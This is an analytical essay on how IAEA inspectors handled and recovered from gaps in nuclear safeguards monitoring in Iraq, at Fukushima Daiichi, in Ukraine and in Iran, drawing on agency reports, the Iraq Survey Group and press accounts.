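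By the end of 1998, according to an IAEA report of January 2003 reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *UNMOVIC/IAEA Report to UN Security Council*, inspectors had established that Iraq had come close to producing highly enriched uranium with machines that separate isotopes magnetically. They had no indication that it had made more than a few grams of bomb material by its own processes. Because documents were missing, they did not know how far it had got with weapon design and centrifuges. They also did not know how much foreign help it had received, and had no evidence that it had given up the programme for good. The IAEA did not regard these questions as an obstacle to long-term monitoring, since its monitoring plan already allowed for them.

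The gap began on 16 December 1998, when the agency withdrew its staff because air strikes were imminent. Iraq helped to prolong it. It stopped submitting its six-monthly declarations and did not agree to readmit the inspectors until September 2002.

### The yearly visits to Tuwaitha

The agency had left some uranium in Iraq because nobody could use it directly in a weapon. It was stored at Location C, near the Tuwaitha nuclear research centre south of Baghdad, and consisted of about 500 tonnes of natural uranium, some depleted uranium and 1.8 tonnes of uranium enriched to 2.6%. The enriched uranium contained about 47 kg of uranium-235, less than the significant quantity of 75 kg. The natural uranium amounted to about 50 significant quantities, but Iraq would have needed an enrichment plant to use it, and inspectors had destroyed the ones it was building.

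Iraq's safeguards agreement of 1972 still applied, and it required an inspection at least every 14 months, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Inspects Iraqi Nuclear Materials*. Small teams therefore went to Location C in January 2000, 2001 and 2002. The first team, of five people, spent four days there with the "limited objective" of verifying that the material was present (IAEA, 2000).

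The visits made it very unlikely that Iraq had fed this uranium into a hidden plant. But inspectors could not look anywhere else, and a hidden plant might have used other uranium. Iraq had once made its own yellowcake (uranium concentrate), and in the early 1980s it had bought uranium abroad without telling the IAEA. The visits also could not reveal work on centrifuges or weapon design, which needs little or no uranium. ElBaradei told the UN General Assembly in October 2001 that the agency could give no assurance about Iraq's compliance, and that the longer the suspension lasted, the longer the agency would take to regain the knowledge it had in 1998 (reproduced in IAEA, 2002).

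Outside Iraq, analysts kept studying satellite images, and from May 2002 the agency reviewed contracts for goods that Iraq wanted to import. By March 2003 it had examined almost 10,000 contract communications and found prohibited items in nine.

### The argument that the gap was evidence of concealment

In 2002 many people thought Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme while inspectors were away, and its record gave them good reason to. According to *Nuclear*, a chapter of the Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report, Iraq began a crash programme after invading Kuwait in 1990 to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. In 1991 it hid equipment and documents, and it admitted its large enrichment effort only after inspectors had seized parts of it. It disclosed much more in 1995, after Husayn Kamil, who had run the programme, defected.

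American intelligence agencies judged in 2002 that Iraq had restarted the programme and could have a weapon by the end of the decade. President George W. Bush said that October that "Iraq is reconstituting its nuclear weapons program", a statement later quoted in the Sun Journal. According to Albright (2003), Bush and his senior officials widely described high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy as key parts for centrifuges. The US Departments of Energy and State disagreed, according to a Carnegie Endowment comparison of pre-war claims.

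The strength of Iraq's refusal to admit inspectors as evidence of a restarted programme depends on how likely Iraq was to refuse them without one. Suppose, with invented figures, that an observer initially thought it 30% likely that Iraq had restarted, and that Iraq would have been 90% likely to refuse inspectors if it had. If Iraq would have been 60% likely to refuse without a programme, the refusal raises the observer's estimate to only 39%. If it would have been only 10% likely to refuse, the estimate rises to 79%.

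The people who drew the stronger conclusion in effect assumed that a government with nothing to hide would admit inspectors, but Iraq's government had other reasons to refuse. The Iraq Survey Group later judged that Saddam Hussein's main aim was to end UN sanctions, and he could bargain with access for inspectors.

### How the inspectors rebuilt their picture

The Security Council adopted resolution 1441 on 8 November 2002, and inspections resumed on 27 November. Inspectors could enter any site without notice and ask to interview anyone in private. They began by checking the sites, material and equipment known from earlier inspections. The seals and the uranium at Location C were intact. Inspectors also revisited the important sites of the old programme, looked for the machine tools they had tagged before 1998, and found all the critical ones.

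Much of what they found had decayed. Iraq had lost foreign suppliers and many skilled staff, and had not maintained its more sophisticated equipment. Fewer than a third of the people who had once worked on centrifuges were still in the company that succeeded their group.

The inspectors then investigated the four years they had missed. Analysts had used satellite images to identify buildings that Iraq had built or altered since 1998, and other governments suspected nuclear work at eight of these sites. Inspectors found no nuclear activity at any of them. By 17 March 2003 they had carried out 237 inspections at 148 locations, 27 of them new to the agency, and had entered more than 1,600 buildings, according to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003). An average of 14 inspectors and other experts did this work.

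Interviews went less smoothly. Iraq supplied a list of 430 key people from the old programme, and the inspectors picked 17 to interview at places the agency chose. At first the scientists refused to talk without an Iraqi official in the room. Later they agreed to come alone but insisted on taping the conversation, which meant the authorities could have listened to it afterwards. Only two eventually spoke in private without a tape. The agency had worked out how to interview Iraqis abroad, where they might have felt safer, but the inspections stopped before any of these interviews took place.

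Environmental monitoring did not depend on anyone's willingness to talk. Inspectors took 91 samples along Iraq's main rivers and canals and 85 more elsewhere, ran three air samplers, and drove a vehicle with radiation detectors about 8,000 km around the country. The river samples contained radioisotopes from permitted medical use, which showed that the survey could detect small releases. The lack of suspicious findings was therefore some evidence against undeclared nuclear work. It was weaker evidence against small-scale work, since a workshop building centrifuges would have released nothing to detect until it put uranium in them.

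Iraq handed over more than 7,000 pages of documents. An IAEA team that included customs investigators and computer forensics specialists visited trading companies and procurement offices, copied another 4,000 pages and retrieved 100 gigabytes of data. In January 2003 inspectors found some 2,000 pages, mostly about lasers and laser enrichment, in a former nuclear scientist's home. The papers added little to what the agency knew about that work, but finding them there showed that relevant records could be in private homes.

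### The tubes, the Niger papers and the missing explosives

An order for strong aluminium tubes with tight tolerances looked suspicious because the spinning part of a centrifuge is a thin-walled cylinder. Iraq said the tubes, 81 mm across, were casings for copies of a rocket it had imported in the 1980s. It had bought 160,000 tubes in 1988 and 1989, but bad storage had ruined most of them.

Inspectors visited the rocket factories, measured samples and read the design papers, purchase records and committee minutes. The tubes' tolerances were based on measurements Iraqi engineers took from a few imported rockets before 1987, and a series of committees had changed them as the project stalled and restarted. In his March 2003 address, published by the IAEA as *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, ElBaradei reported that the tubes were probably not meant for centrifuges and that Iraq was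 very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them in one.

The agency also examined documents that appeared to record an agreement for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq between 1999 and 2001. Experts compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government and concluded that they were forgeries. The IAEA rejected this particular allegation, but did not treat the forgery as proof that Iraq had never tried to buy uranium.

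Inspectors could not fully verify what Iraq had done with 32 tonnes of HMX during the gap. HMX is a powerful explosive with civilian uses, but it can also compress the nuclear material in a weapon. In 1998 inspectors had left 228 tonnes under seal. Iraq declared that it had since removed 32 tonnes and mixed them with sulphur to make explosives for quarries, mainly at cement plants. Inspectors verified and resealed the remaining 196 tonnes, followed the paper trail and found traces of HMX where Iraq said it had stored the material. But they could not measure how much HMX had exploded in quarries years earlier, so they could not rule out that Iraq had kept a few tonnes.

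### How firmly the IAEA worded its conclusion

On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that after three months of intrusive inspections the agency had "to date found no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. In its April report, the agency repeated this finding as of 17 March, the day it had to withdraw its staff ahead of the invasion. The agency wrote that it would have needed more time to reach a definitive conclusion about weapon design. With continued Iraqi cooperation, it expected to be able to give "credible assurance" within another two to three months, though still with some uncertainty. It planned to follow this with permanent monitoring, so that anything the inspectors had missed would be harder to use.

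Closing a four-year gap would therefore have taken six or seven months of inspection, in a country whose programme the IAEA already knew well.

The inspectors' results should have lowered suspicion considerably, though not to the same level for everyone. If the inspections had a one-in-five chance of missing a revived programme, the observer whose suspicion had risen to 39% should have lowered it to about 11%, and the one at 79% to about 44%. Anyone who thought the inspectors easy to fool would have lowered it less. Iraq had fooled them before 1991, but in those years they had mostly visited sites it declared.

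### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The US Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence commissioned the Iraq Survey Group, which worked from May 2003 to September 2004, according to the CIA. The group's nuclear findings were close to the IAEA's.

| Question | IAEA, March 2003 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programme | No evidence or plausible indication of revival | Ended in 1991, with no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it |
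| Aluminium tubes | Probably not for centrifuges | Best explained by 81 mm rockets, despite some inconsistencies |
| Uranium from abroad | Niger papers forged, no indication of attempts since 1990 | No evidence of attempts after 1991, and one offer that Iraq turned down |
| Uranium in Iraq | Known stock under seal | Known stock accounted for in June 2004, after soldiers had found 16 more drums of old yellowcake and waste |
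| Hidden records | Laser papers in one scientist's home | Two enrichment scientists had kept documents and equipment |
| Future intentions | No evidence by 1998 that Iraq had given up for good | Several senior officials assumed that Saddam would restart once sanctions ended |

The survey group had advantages that no inspector had. The government had fallen, its files were open, and the group could question people who no longer had to fear it. At the intelligence service's headquarters, the group found a May 2001 report from Iraq's embassy in Nairobi about a Ugandan businessman who had offered to sell uranium. The embassy had told him that Iraq did not deal in such materials. An internal report like this is better evidence than a declaration to the UN, because its writer had no obvious reason to expect foreign readers.

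The group's evidence also had flaws. Looters had stripped many of the sites before investigators arrived, and some of the officials contradicted one another or themselves. Engineers had earlier accepted lower-quality tubes for the same rockets, which left it unclear why Iraq later insisted on such high specifications. The group attributed this to bureaucratic momentum and found no link to centrifuges. But it was working for the government that had made the accusation, so it had a strong incentive to find a programme if one existed.

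The IAEA had missed a small but important set of prohibited documents and components, which the head of the old centrifuge programme had kept, apparently against orders. The agency had listed centrifuge records among the missing items in 1998. The documents and components would have saved Iraq time in a later restart, but it would still have had to build thousands of centrifuges. The Iraqi officials' remarks about Saddam's plans are a different kind of evidence, because inspectors can look for equipment and material, but no instrument can detect what a ruler intends to do after sanctions end.

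### Why Iraq is a limited test

After most gaps, inspectors never learn whether their conclusion was right. In Iraq, another team with much better access checked the conclusion within 18 months and largely confirmed it. This is good evidence that inspectors can recover from a long absence without raising a false alarm. It is weaker evidence that they would have detected a real programme, because Iraq did not have one at the time.

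The inspectors also worked under conditions that other states are unlikely to accept. The Security Council had banned all nuclear activity in Iraq except the use of radioisotopes in medicine, farming and industry. Almost any trace of uranium processing since 1991 would therefore have been evidence of a violation, whereas inspectors in a country with working enrichment plants must distinguish permitted traces from forbidden ones. The inspectors in Iraq could also enter presidential compounds and private homes. Iraq was cooperating more as an army gathered on its border, and ElBaradei thought this cooperation might be a result of "ever-increasing pressure".

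The earlier dismantlement helped at least as much. To run a secret programme, Iraq would have had to replace plants that bombing and inspectors had destroyed, while under sanctions and relying on a shrinking group of specialists whose names the agency knew. The 1998 baseline was also unusually detailed, with serial-numbered machines, mapped buildings and years of environmental samples. The agency kept a small Iraq office running throughout the gap. Inspectors in North Korea would have neither a verified baseline nor an earlier dismantlement to build on.

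### Looting at Tuwaitha

The invasion opened a second gap, with a far better baseline than the first. Inspectors had counted, weighed and sampled the uranium at Location C from 9 to 11 December 2002 and found no discrepancies. American troops reached the site in April 2003. ElBaradei asked the United States to protect the site and stated that the US was responsible for security there until inspectors returned (IAEA, 2003). The US government gave assurances, but reports of looting followed.

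An IAEA team returned from 7 to 23 June with the agreement of the Coalition Provisional Authority, the occupying administration. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Safeguards Agreement* (2003) describes what the team found. Seals had been removed from both storage buildings. In one building, many containers were missing, others were empty, and uranium compounds covered a large part of the floor. The looters had upended the containers and seem to have wanted them more than the contents. Inspectors collected the material, sorted it by type as far as they could, repacked it and measured it again.

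The inspectors estimated that at least 10 kg of uranium compounds could have been dispersed, and gave the example of a few grams sticking to the inside of each of about 200 emptied containers. That would account for only about a kilogram, since 10 kg would require 50 grams in each. The agency saw no proliferation concern, as 10 kg is about a thousandth of a significant quantity of natural uranium. The Washington Times (2003) reported a different worry, that terrorists might have taken radioactive sources from the site for a "dirty bomb", which spreads contamination without a nuclear explosion.

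In 2004 the United States removed the 1.8 tonnes of enriched uranium with the consent of Iraq's interim government. That August, inspectors verified the remaining 550 tonnes of nuclear material.

### The explosives at Al Qaqaa

In January 2003 inspectors verified almost 195 tonnes of the high explosive HMX in nine sealed bunkers at Al Qaqaa, a weapons complex outside Baghdad, and in early March they found the seals intact. In October 2004 Iraq's Ministry of Science and Technology told the IAEA by letter that the HMX was gone, along with 141 tonnes of RDX and 6 tonnes of PETN, two other high explosives that inspectors had monitored but not sealed. The ministry blamed looting after 9 April 2003. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan (2004) forwarded this report to the Security Council in *Letter dated 25 October 2004 from the Secretary-General*.

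The ministry took its figures from a July 2002 declaration, not from a fresh count. Albright and Hinderstein (2004) found that only 3 tonnes of the RDX had been at Al Qaqaa, while 125 tonnes were at another site about 30 miles away. Iraq had declared 10 tonnes as used between 1998 and 2002, and the IAEA had been unable to account for another 3 tonnes before the war.

American officials suggested that the explosives might have disappeared before their troops controlled the area, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Explosives disappear from Iraqi facility*. The Iraqi government might have hidden them deliberately if its forces moved them before the invasion reached Baghdad, but if looters took them afterwards, the occupying forces had failed to guard them. In *U.N. nuclear agency confirms that tons of explosives missing in Iraq*, an IAEA spokeswoman told the Associated Press that the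 agency did not know what had happened to the explosives or when.

An American television crew had filmed a seal that was still intact on the door of bunker 38, and Albright and Hinderstein matched it to an IAEA inspection record. The HMX in that bunker had therefore survived until the filming, unless somebody had got in another way. A satellite image from November 2003 showed at least four of the nine sealed bunkers still standing, so air strikes had not destroyed everything. Neither the footage nor the satellite image showed who had emptied the bunkers.

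### Broken seals with nobody to ask

When inspectors find a broken seal, they first give the state a chance to explain, as Heinonen notes in his paper for UNIDIR. Even a false explanation is useful, because inspectors can check it against records and measurements. In June 2003 Iraq had no government to provide an explanation. Looters were breaking into buildings across the country, so a missing seal was almost no evidence of a plan to divert material. Inspectors at Tuwaitha could do without an explanation because most of the uranium was still there and they could weigh it. They could not do this at Al Qaqaa, where they had an exact baseline but no material left to measure.

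The same thing happened to the machine tools. In early 2003 inspectors had accounted for every critical machine they had tagged. By October 2004 satellite images showed that entire buildings that had housed such equipment had been dismantled, and an IAEA official told the Arms Control Association that the removal was "apparently widespread and systematic". Security Council rules required Iraq and any country that imported the machines to notify the agency, but the IAEA (2004) reported that it had received no notification from any state since March 2003. It had traced some industrial items from monitored sites to other countries, but none of the high-precision machines.

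## Fukushima and Ukraine: gaps that the state did not intend

When looters broke the seals at Tuwaitha, Iraq had no government to help the inspectors. The IAEA also lost parts of its monitoring at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 and in Ukraine since 2022, through events that neither state had planned, but both governments wanted the agency to restore it. The two cases show how much monitoring inspectors can restore when the state responsible for the material supports them.

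### Ordinary failures

Seals and cameras also fail without any disaster. The agency has tens of thousands of seals and well over a thousand cameras in use. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), its safeguards department had about 55,600 active items of equipment, including laboratory instruments and computers, at headquarters and in 59 states in June 2025.

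For the year to June 2025, the agency reported an availability above 99.9% for its digital cameras, electronic seals, unattended monitors and measuring instruments. It defines the figure as:

availability = 1 − (system failures ÷ total number of system uses)

Fewer than one use in a thousand therefore ended in a failure. The figure does not measure the share of time that a camera was recording, and it leaves out the metal seals that workers catch with trolleys. It also counts failures of whole systems, which the agency builds with backup parts. If a system has two interchangeable recorders that fail independently, each in 3% of uses, both fail in 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09% of uses. The system is then more than 99.9% reliable even though each recorder is fairly unreliable.

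When a camera fails or a worker accidentally breaks a seal, the operator reports it, and inspectors replace the device and check whether anything else covered the same period. Under dual containment and surveillance, the agency's strict rule requires a new measurement even if the second device kept a good record. If the failure leads to an anomaly, the agency can close it by re-verifying the material. Many devices now send their data to the agency's offices, so staff can notice a fault long before the next visit.

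### Fukushima Daiichi: the fuel that inspectors could reach

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut all power to three working reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, and their cores partly melted. *Responding to Evolving Safeguards Challenges at Fukushima Dai-ichi* (Murray, Persin and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of what happened to safeguards. Murray, Persin and their colleagues work for the IAEA, Japan's safeguards office and the plant's operator, TEPCO, so they are describing their own work.

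The agency had a good baseline because it had verified the inventory at each facility every year and made random inspections in between. At the time of the accident, the site held 14,633 fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that operators load into a reactor. After the accident, the cameras had no power, the seals on the reactor cores were out of reach, and radiation kept inspectors off the site. Redundant equipment did not help because everything had failed for the same reason.

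The IAEA opened an anomaly for every facility on the Fukushima site. It monitored the site through satellite images and open sources, and carried out extra inspections elsewhere in Japan. The extra inspections made sense because anyone who stole spent fuel would have needed somewhere to take it and a plant to extract the plutonium.

Inspectors first returned in October 2011, seven months after the accident. They went to the least damaged buildings: Units 5 and 6, a storage pond shared by all the reactors, and a store of dry casks. They installed new cameras and replaced seals where they could, but conditions did not yet allow them to verify the fuel in the ponds. The new cameras and seals therefore covered an inventory that nobody had checked since before the accident. Once the cranes worked again, inspectors verified the fuel and finished these buildings within four years.

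| Where the fuel was in March 2011 | Fuel assemblies | Status in August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Units 5 and 6, shared pond and dry casks | 10,029 | Re-verified within four years |
| Unit 4 pond | 1,535 | Re-verified by the end of 2014 |
| Unit 3 pond | 566 | Re-verified after removal ended in February 2021 |
| Unit 1 and 2 ponds | 1,007 | Awaiting removal |
| Cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 | 1,496 | Partly melted, out of reach |

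By the end of 2014 the agency had re-verified 79% of the assemblies. Over the next six years the share rose only to 83%, because inspectors could not check fuel in the wrecked buildings until TEPCO had built covers and cranes and moved the fuel to the shared pond. Cameras recorded the casks leaving Unit 4 and arriving at the pond.

The fuel from Unit 3 was harder to measure. Inspectors normally check spent fuel by looking for Cherenkov light, the faint glow that its radiation produces in water. Rubble and deposits blocked the light from some assemblies. Inspectors examined every assembly with a new, more sensitive viewer and measured the gamma radiation of those whose glow they could not see. Deposits had also covered the serial numbers of some fresh assemblies. Inspectors used a modified detector to check these for uranium-235, which confirmed that they were fuel but did not identify the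 individual assemblies. TEPCO later developed tools to clean the numbers.

For Units 3 to 6 and the two stores, excluding Unit 3's core, the agency could then say that the fuel in its accounts was still there. It could also say more than inspectors usually can about what had happened during the gap. Units 1 to 3 were wrecked, Unit 4 had no fuel in its core, and Units 5 and 6 had been shut down for maintenance, so nobody could have used them to breed undeclared plutonium while the cameras were not recording.

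### Watching the fuel that nobody could reach

The ponds at Units 1 and 3 were exposed, and TEPCO had put up cranes outside the buildings. The IAEA worried that somebody might use one to lift spent fuel out. It installed cameras on a hillside facing the reactors, with two neutron detectors and two gamma detectors that can register an unshielded fuel assembly leaving a pond. A heavy cask could block the radiation, but the cameras should record the crane lifting it. As TEPCO opened new routes into the buildings, the agency put cameras on those too.

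According to *Current Status of Safeguards at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*, outdoor cameras began monitoring Units 1 to 3 in mid-2014, more than three years after the accident. A later check found all the fuel still in Unit 3's pond, which also accounted for that fuel during the period before the cameras. The 1,007 assemblies in the ponds at Units 1 and 2 have had no such check. In 2021 TEPCO planned to start moving Unit 2's fuel between the 2024 and 2026 financial years, and Unit 1's in 2027 or 2028.

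The third measure was short-notice visits. Japan's additional protocol already let inspectors visit any place on the site, but it requires such visits to be selective, so the agency could not visit the same few buildings every month on that basis. Japan removed this obstacle by inviting routine visits under a separate article, which lets a state offer more access than it is obliged to give. The two sides agreed on a list of buildings that inspectors could enter quickly, and TEPCO told the agency in advance what work it planned, so inspectors could check whether the actual work matched. Inspectors can also ask to see places not on the list, but safety checks may delay these visits.

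*Safeguards at Post Accident Facility* (Dyck, Aruga and colleagues, 2018) describes a joint task force, set up in May 2012, in which the IAEA, the Japanese government and TEPCO worked on these problems. TEPCO passed on radiation surveys and video from its robots, and Japan paid for an expert at the IAEA to work on the site. Inspectors relied on TEPCO for much of what they knew about the inside of the reactors, so the cameras, detectors and visits were important as independent checks on the company's information.

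### What the IAEA concludes about Japan

The agency has continued to draw its broader conclusion for Japan since the accident, although inspectors have not verified all the nuclear material there. Murray and colleagues write that the agency provides assurance "indirectly" for the material it cannot reach. The cameras, detectors and visits have shown no sign that anyone has removed fuel, and the radiation makes removing it very difficult.

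The anomaly at Unit 3 remains open even though its pond is empty, because inspectors cannot verify the core until TEPCO recovers it. The melted fuel can no longer be counted as separate items, but the IAEA cannot treat it as waste either. TEPCO planned to take small samples from Unit 2 with a robotic arm first, then retrieve larger amounts, and turn to Units 1 and 3 in the longer term. In 2025 the IAEA reported that its task force with Japan was still working on the site's long-term verification problems.

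Removing the melted fuel will probably not allow the IAEA to account for all the nuclear material. If, for illustration, each of the 1,496 assemblies contained 1 kg of plutonium, the three cores would hold about 187 significant quantities. Even the 1% uncertainty that the IAEA expects of a reprocessing plant would amount to about 15 kg, almost two significant quantities. Measuring fuel fused with steel and concrete should be harder than measuring solutions in a plant. The agency may therefore always have to rely partly on evidence that nothing left the buildings.

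An operator who stores fuel in dry casks knowingly creates a similar problem, because inspectors cannot see into a closed cask. The IAEA therefore checks the fuel more strictly before the cask is closed, using an instrument that can detect rods missing from an assembly. By 2021 it had done this at Fukushima for most of the 1,625 assemblies in 28 casks. Inspectors had no chance to measure the fuel in the reactor cores this way before it melted.

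### Ukraine: missing data and occupied plants

On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine reported to the IAEA that it had lost control of the nuclear material at Chornobyl. It sent a second report, about the Zaporizhzhia power plant, on 4 March, and a third in July about three small sites in the south-east. The reports meant that Ukraine could no longer vouch for the material, not that any of it was missing.

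The first gap was in the data that the IAEA's devices send to its Vienna headquarters. Grossi announced on 9 March that the agency had lost its connection to the systems at Chornobyl, according to Lokmat Times' *IAEA says restored remote transfer of safeguards data from Chornobyl NPP*. Russian troops left the site at the end of the month, and inspectors and technicians who visited on 26 and 27 April upgraded the monitoring systems and set up satellite links. In May the IAEA's *Update 75* (2022) reported that transmission was complete again after a two-month interruption. The agency had also recovered the data from all the unattended monitoring systems at the site, according to TASS's *IAEA says remote transfer of Chernobyl NPP monitoring data restored* (2022). By early July part of the transmission from Chornobyl had failed again.

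Russian forces had controlled Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear power plant, since March 2022, while its Ukrainian staff continued to run it. The IAEA lost its data connection to the plant from 30 May to 12 June 2022 and again from 25 June to 1 July. *The connection between Zaporizhia NPP and IAEA is restored* (2022), by the plant's Ukrainian operator, Energoatom, attributes the second loss to the occupiers, who had cut off the Ukrainian mobile networks that carried the data. Energoatom found another way to restore the link.

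The cameras had kept recording while the link was down. Interfax's *Zaporizhzhya NPP restores remote data transfer to IAEA after 10-day interruption* (2022) dates the reconnection to 10 June and cites Energoatom's statement that the plant's servers stored the data from the first interruption and sent them on afterwards. Inspectors then reviewed the images to confirm that they had not lost continuity of knowledge, as Bellona's *Germany wants independence from Russian nuclear fuel, using Rosatom as a bridge* reports. The review was necessary because the images had spent almost two weeks in a plant under military occupation, and the reconnection showed only that data were arriving again.

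Grossi insisted that remote data were "not a substitute for the physical presence of IAEA inspectors". Cameras cannot measure fuel. Agency staff were absent from Zaporizhzhia for more than six months, from before the invasion until Grossi led a mission there at the start of September 2022. The agency has kept staff there since. It later stationed teams at Chornobyl and the other three power plants, and by late August 2025 the missions had taken up 474 person-months. Their main purpose is nuclear safety, but safeguards inspectors join them when an inventory or a fuel transfer is due.

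### What the IAEA concludes about Ukraine

The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025) covers June to August 2025. All the data from the agency's cameras, seals and monitors reached headquarters, even though Zaporizhzhia lost all outside power for more than three and a half hours on 4 July and ran on diesel generators. Inspectors verified inventories at a number of facilities and checked spent fuel on its way to a central store at Chornobyl. The agency had not found "any indication that would give rise to a proliferation concern". The Jerusalem Post reported that it used the same words in September 2022, when its staff had been at Zaporizhzhia for only a few days. The 2025 finding draws on three more years of inspections than the 2022 one, which must have relied heavily on remote data.

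The IAEA still does not have free movement at Zaporizhzhia. The restrictions it reports there concern its assessment of safety and security. In July 2025, for example, the plant refused its request to see a building that drones had hit. The IAEA does not recognise Russia's claim to the plant, so Ukraine's safeguards agreement still applies, and Ukraine remains responsible for nuclear material in a plant it does not control.

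The agency has continued to report in 2026. The UK government's *Nuclear safety, security and safeguards in Ukraine* (2026), a response to the March report, focuses on the growing danger of an accident as attacks damage the power grid. In September the EU thanked the agency for its latest report and continued presence (EEAS, *EU Statement on Agenda item 7*, 2026).

### Does cooperation matter more than time?

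Comparison with other cases suggests that the state's intent matters. In 1994 North Korea took only a few weeks to unload its reactor in a way that destroyed the evidence of the core's history. At Fukushima thousands of fuel assemblies went unverified for years, and the IAEA re-verified most of them without accusing anyone. Iran has refused access to its enriched uranium, and in June 2026 the IAEA (2026) reported that Iran had not engaged on older unresolved questions either.

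But time also mattered at Fukushima. Inspectors stayed away from the site for seven months, longer than the conversion time of one to three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel. If somebody had taken fuel in March 2011, the inspectors might have learned of it too late. Cooperation let the agency establish afterwards that the fuel was still there, but could not give it timely warning. The two interruptions at Zaporizhzhia each lasted less than a month, and the one at Chornobyl lasted two months, which is within the range of conversion times.

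The type of material may matter as much as the state's attitude in recovering from a gap in monitoring. Spent fuel assemblies are large, numbered and dangerously radioactive, and the radiation that kept inspectors out of Fukushima would also have kept thieves out. The state's cooperation would help less after a gap at a working enrichment plant, where inspectors would also have to find out what the centrifuges had produced.

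Cooperation is also weaker evidence of innocence when a guilty state can cooperate with little risk of being caught. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 1% chance that a state has diverted material, and expects 90% of innocent states and 10% of guilty ones to open the site. If the state opens the site, the chance falls to about 0.1%. If 80% of guilty states would open it, because inspectors could not get near the material, the chance falls only to 0.9%. Short-notice visits make Japan's cooperation more convincing because they could expose a false account of the work on the site.

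Ukraine's government cooperated with inspectors, but Russia occupied the Zaporizhzhia plant. The monitoring record there survived partly because the equipment stored its own data, and inspectors could enter only with Russia's permission. Russia had little reason to steal spent fuel because it already has a large stock of weapons plutonium. The case is therefore weak evidence of how well a record would survive under an occupier that wanted the material.

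Nobody has checked the agency's conclusions about Japan or Ukraine the way the Iraq Survey Group checked its conclusions about Iraq. Both governments were also under little suspicion beforehand, and neither wanted the gap. Separating the effect of cooperation from the effect of time would require a case in which a cooperative state lost track of something small and portable, such as separated plutonium, for several years.

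## Iran, 2021 to early 2025: cameras whose recordings inspectors could not see

In February 2021 the IAEA accepted a longer and much less certain wait for its recordings in Iran than the delay of about two weeks at Zaporizhzhia. Its cameras would go on filming the workshops where Iran made centrifuge parts, but Iran would keep the recordings until the United States lifted its sanctions under a revived nuclear deal. The two countries never revived the deal, and by early 2025 inspectors still had not seen the recordings.

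### The arrangement of February 2021

Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions, and let inspectors see much more than its safeguards agreement requires. President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. A year later Iran began abandoning the deal's limits step by step.

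Davenport (2021), in *Iran, IAEA Reach Monitoring Agreement*, explains that Iran's parliament passed a law in December 2020 meant to push the United States to lift the sanctions sooner. Under this law, Iran told the IAEA it would stop applying its additional protocol and the deal's other monitoring measures on 23 February 2021. Grossi flew to Tehran and on 21 February agreed with the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation on a "temporary bilateral technical understanding" that let the agency's equipment keep running for up to three months.

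Iran kept the annex containing the details confidential, saying that it had to hide the exact location of its key facilities. *Iran, IAEA reach 'temporary bilateral technical understanding'* (2021), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, gives the Iranian organisation's account of the terms. Iran would store the data without giving the IAEA access. If the United States fully lifted the sanctions within three months, Iran would hand the data over. Otherwise it would "erase them forever". Grossi called the arrangement a "reasonable result".

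### What the agency was tracking

Inspectors kept visiting Iran's enrichment plants because the ordinary safeguards agreement covers them. The cameras whose recordings they could not see mostly recorded equipment. In the IR-1, Iran's oldest centrifuge, the rotor assembly is about 180 cm long and made of aluminium tubes 40 cm long and 10.5 cm across, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*. Bellows, thin flexible joints of very strong steel, connect the tubes and let the assembly bend slightly as it spins faster. Counting rotors and bellows therefore gives a close estimate of how many centrifuges a state can build.

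The agency also monitored uranium ore concentrate, or yellowcake, and heavy water, which slows neutrons in a type of reactor that can produce plutonium from natural uranium. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), issued on 23 February, contains the last baseline for all of these. The agency's later reports on the subject have the same title.

| Item | Baseline in February 2021 | What inspectors could still check afterwards |
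|---|---|---|
| Rotor tubes and bellows | All declared parts under continuous monitoring | Centrifuges that Iran had installed at declared plants |
| Centrifuges in storage | All under continuous monitoring | Nothing |
| Heavy water | 131.4 tonnes | Satellite images of the production plant |
| Uranium ore concentrate | Production and stock open to verification | Nothing |
| Enriched uranium | 2,967.8 kg | Uranium that operators had taken out of the centrifuges, and a full inventory once a year |

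The baseline for rotors was already flawed. Iran was making some tubes from carbon fibre that the agency had not monitored, so inspectors could not work out from the fibre supply how many tubes Iran could make.

The count of enriched uranium also became less exact. Inspectors could no longer read the instruments that measured uranium inside the plants, so the agency had to estimate the total between yearly inventories. Inspectors still weighed and sampled the uranium that came out of the plants.

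### Why the record was only postponed

Inspectors lost access to the recordings in February 2021 but could still hope to recover them if the cameras kept running, inspectors replaced the storage media in time, and the media survived under seal until Iran released them. Inspectors would then have had to compare the footage with Iran's account of how many rotors it had made.

The seals made it hard for Iran to edit the recordings without leaving signs, but Iran could still destroy them, and it had already said it might.

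The arrangement also let Iran decide later whether anybody would see the evidence. If its staff had carried rotors out of a workshop in front of a camera, Iran could have declined to release that recording. Inspectors could have inferred little from the refusal, because Iran had already given a political reason for withholding everything. Even a complete release would have come too late to serve as a warning. Inspectors viewing March 2021 footage in 2022 could have seen that rotors had left the workshop, but Iran would already have had time to use them.

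### The attack on the Karaj workshop

On 24 May 2021 Iran and the IAEA extended the arrangement by a month, and inspectors serviced the equipment and replaced the storage media, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring* (2021). Four days later Iran wrote that the understanding had expired and that it had only decided not to erase the data for up to a month. In June Grossi asked what would happen after that, and the IAEA reported that Iran had not replied as of 25 June. The agency then relied on informal indications from Iranian officials that the cameras were still recording.

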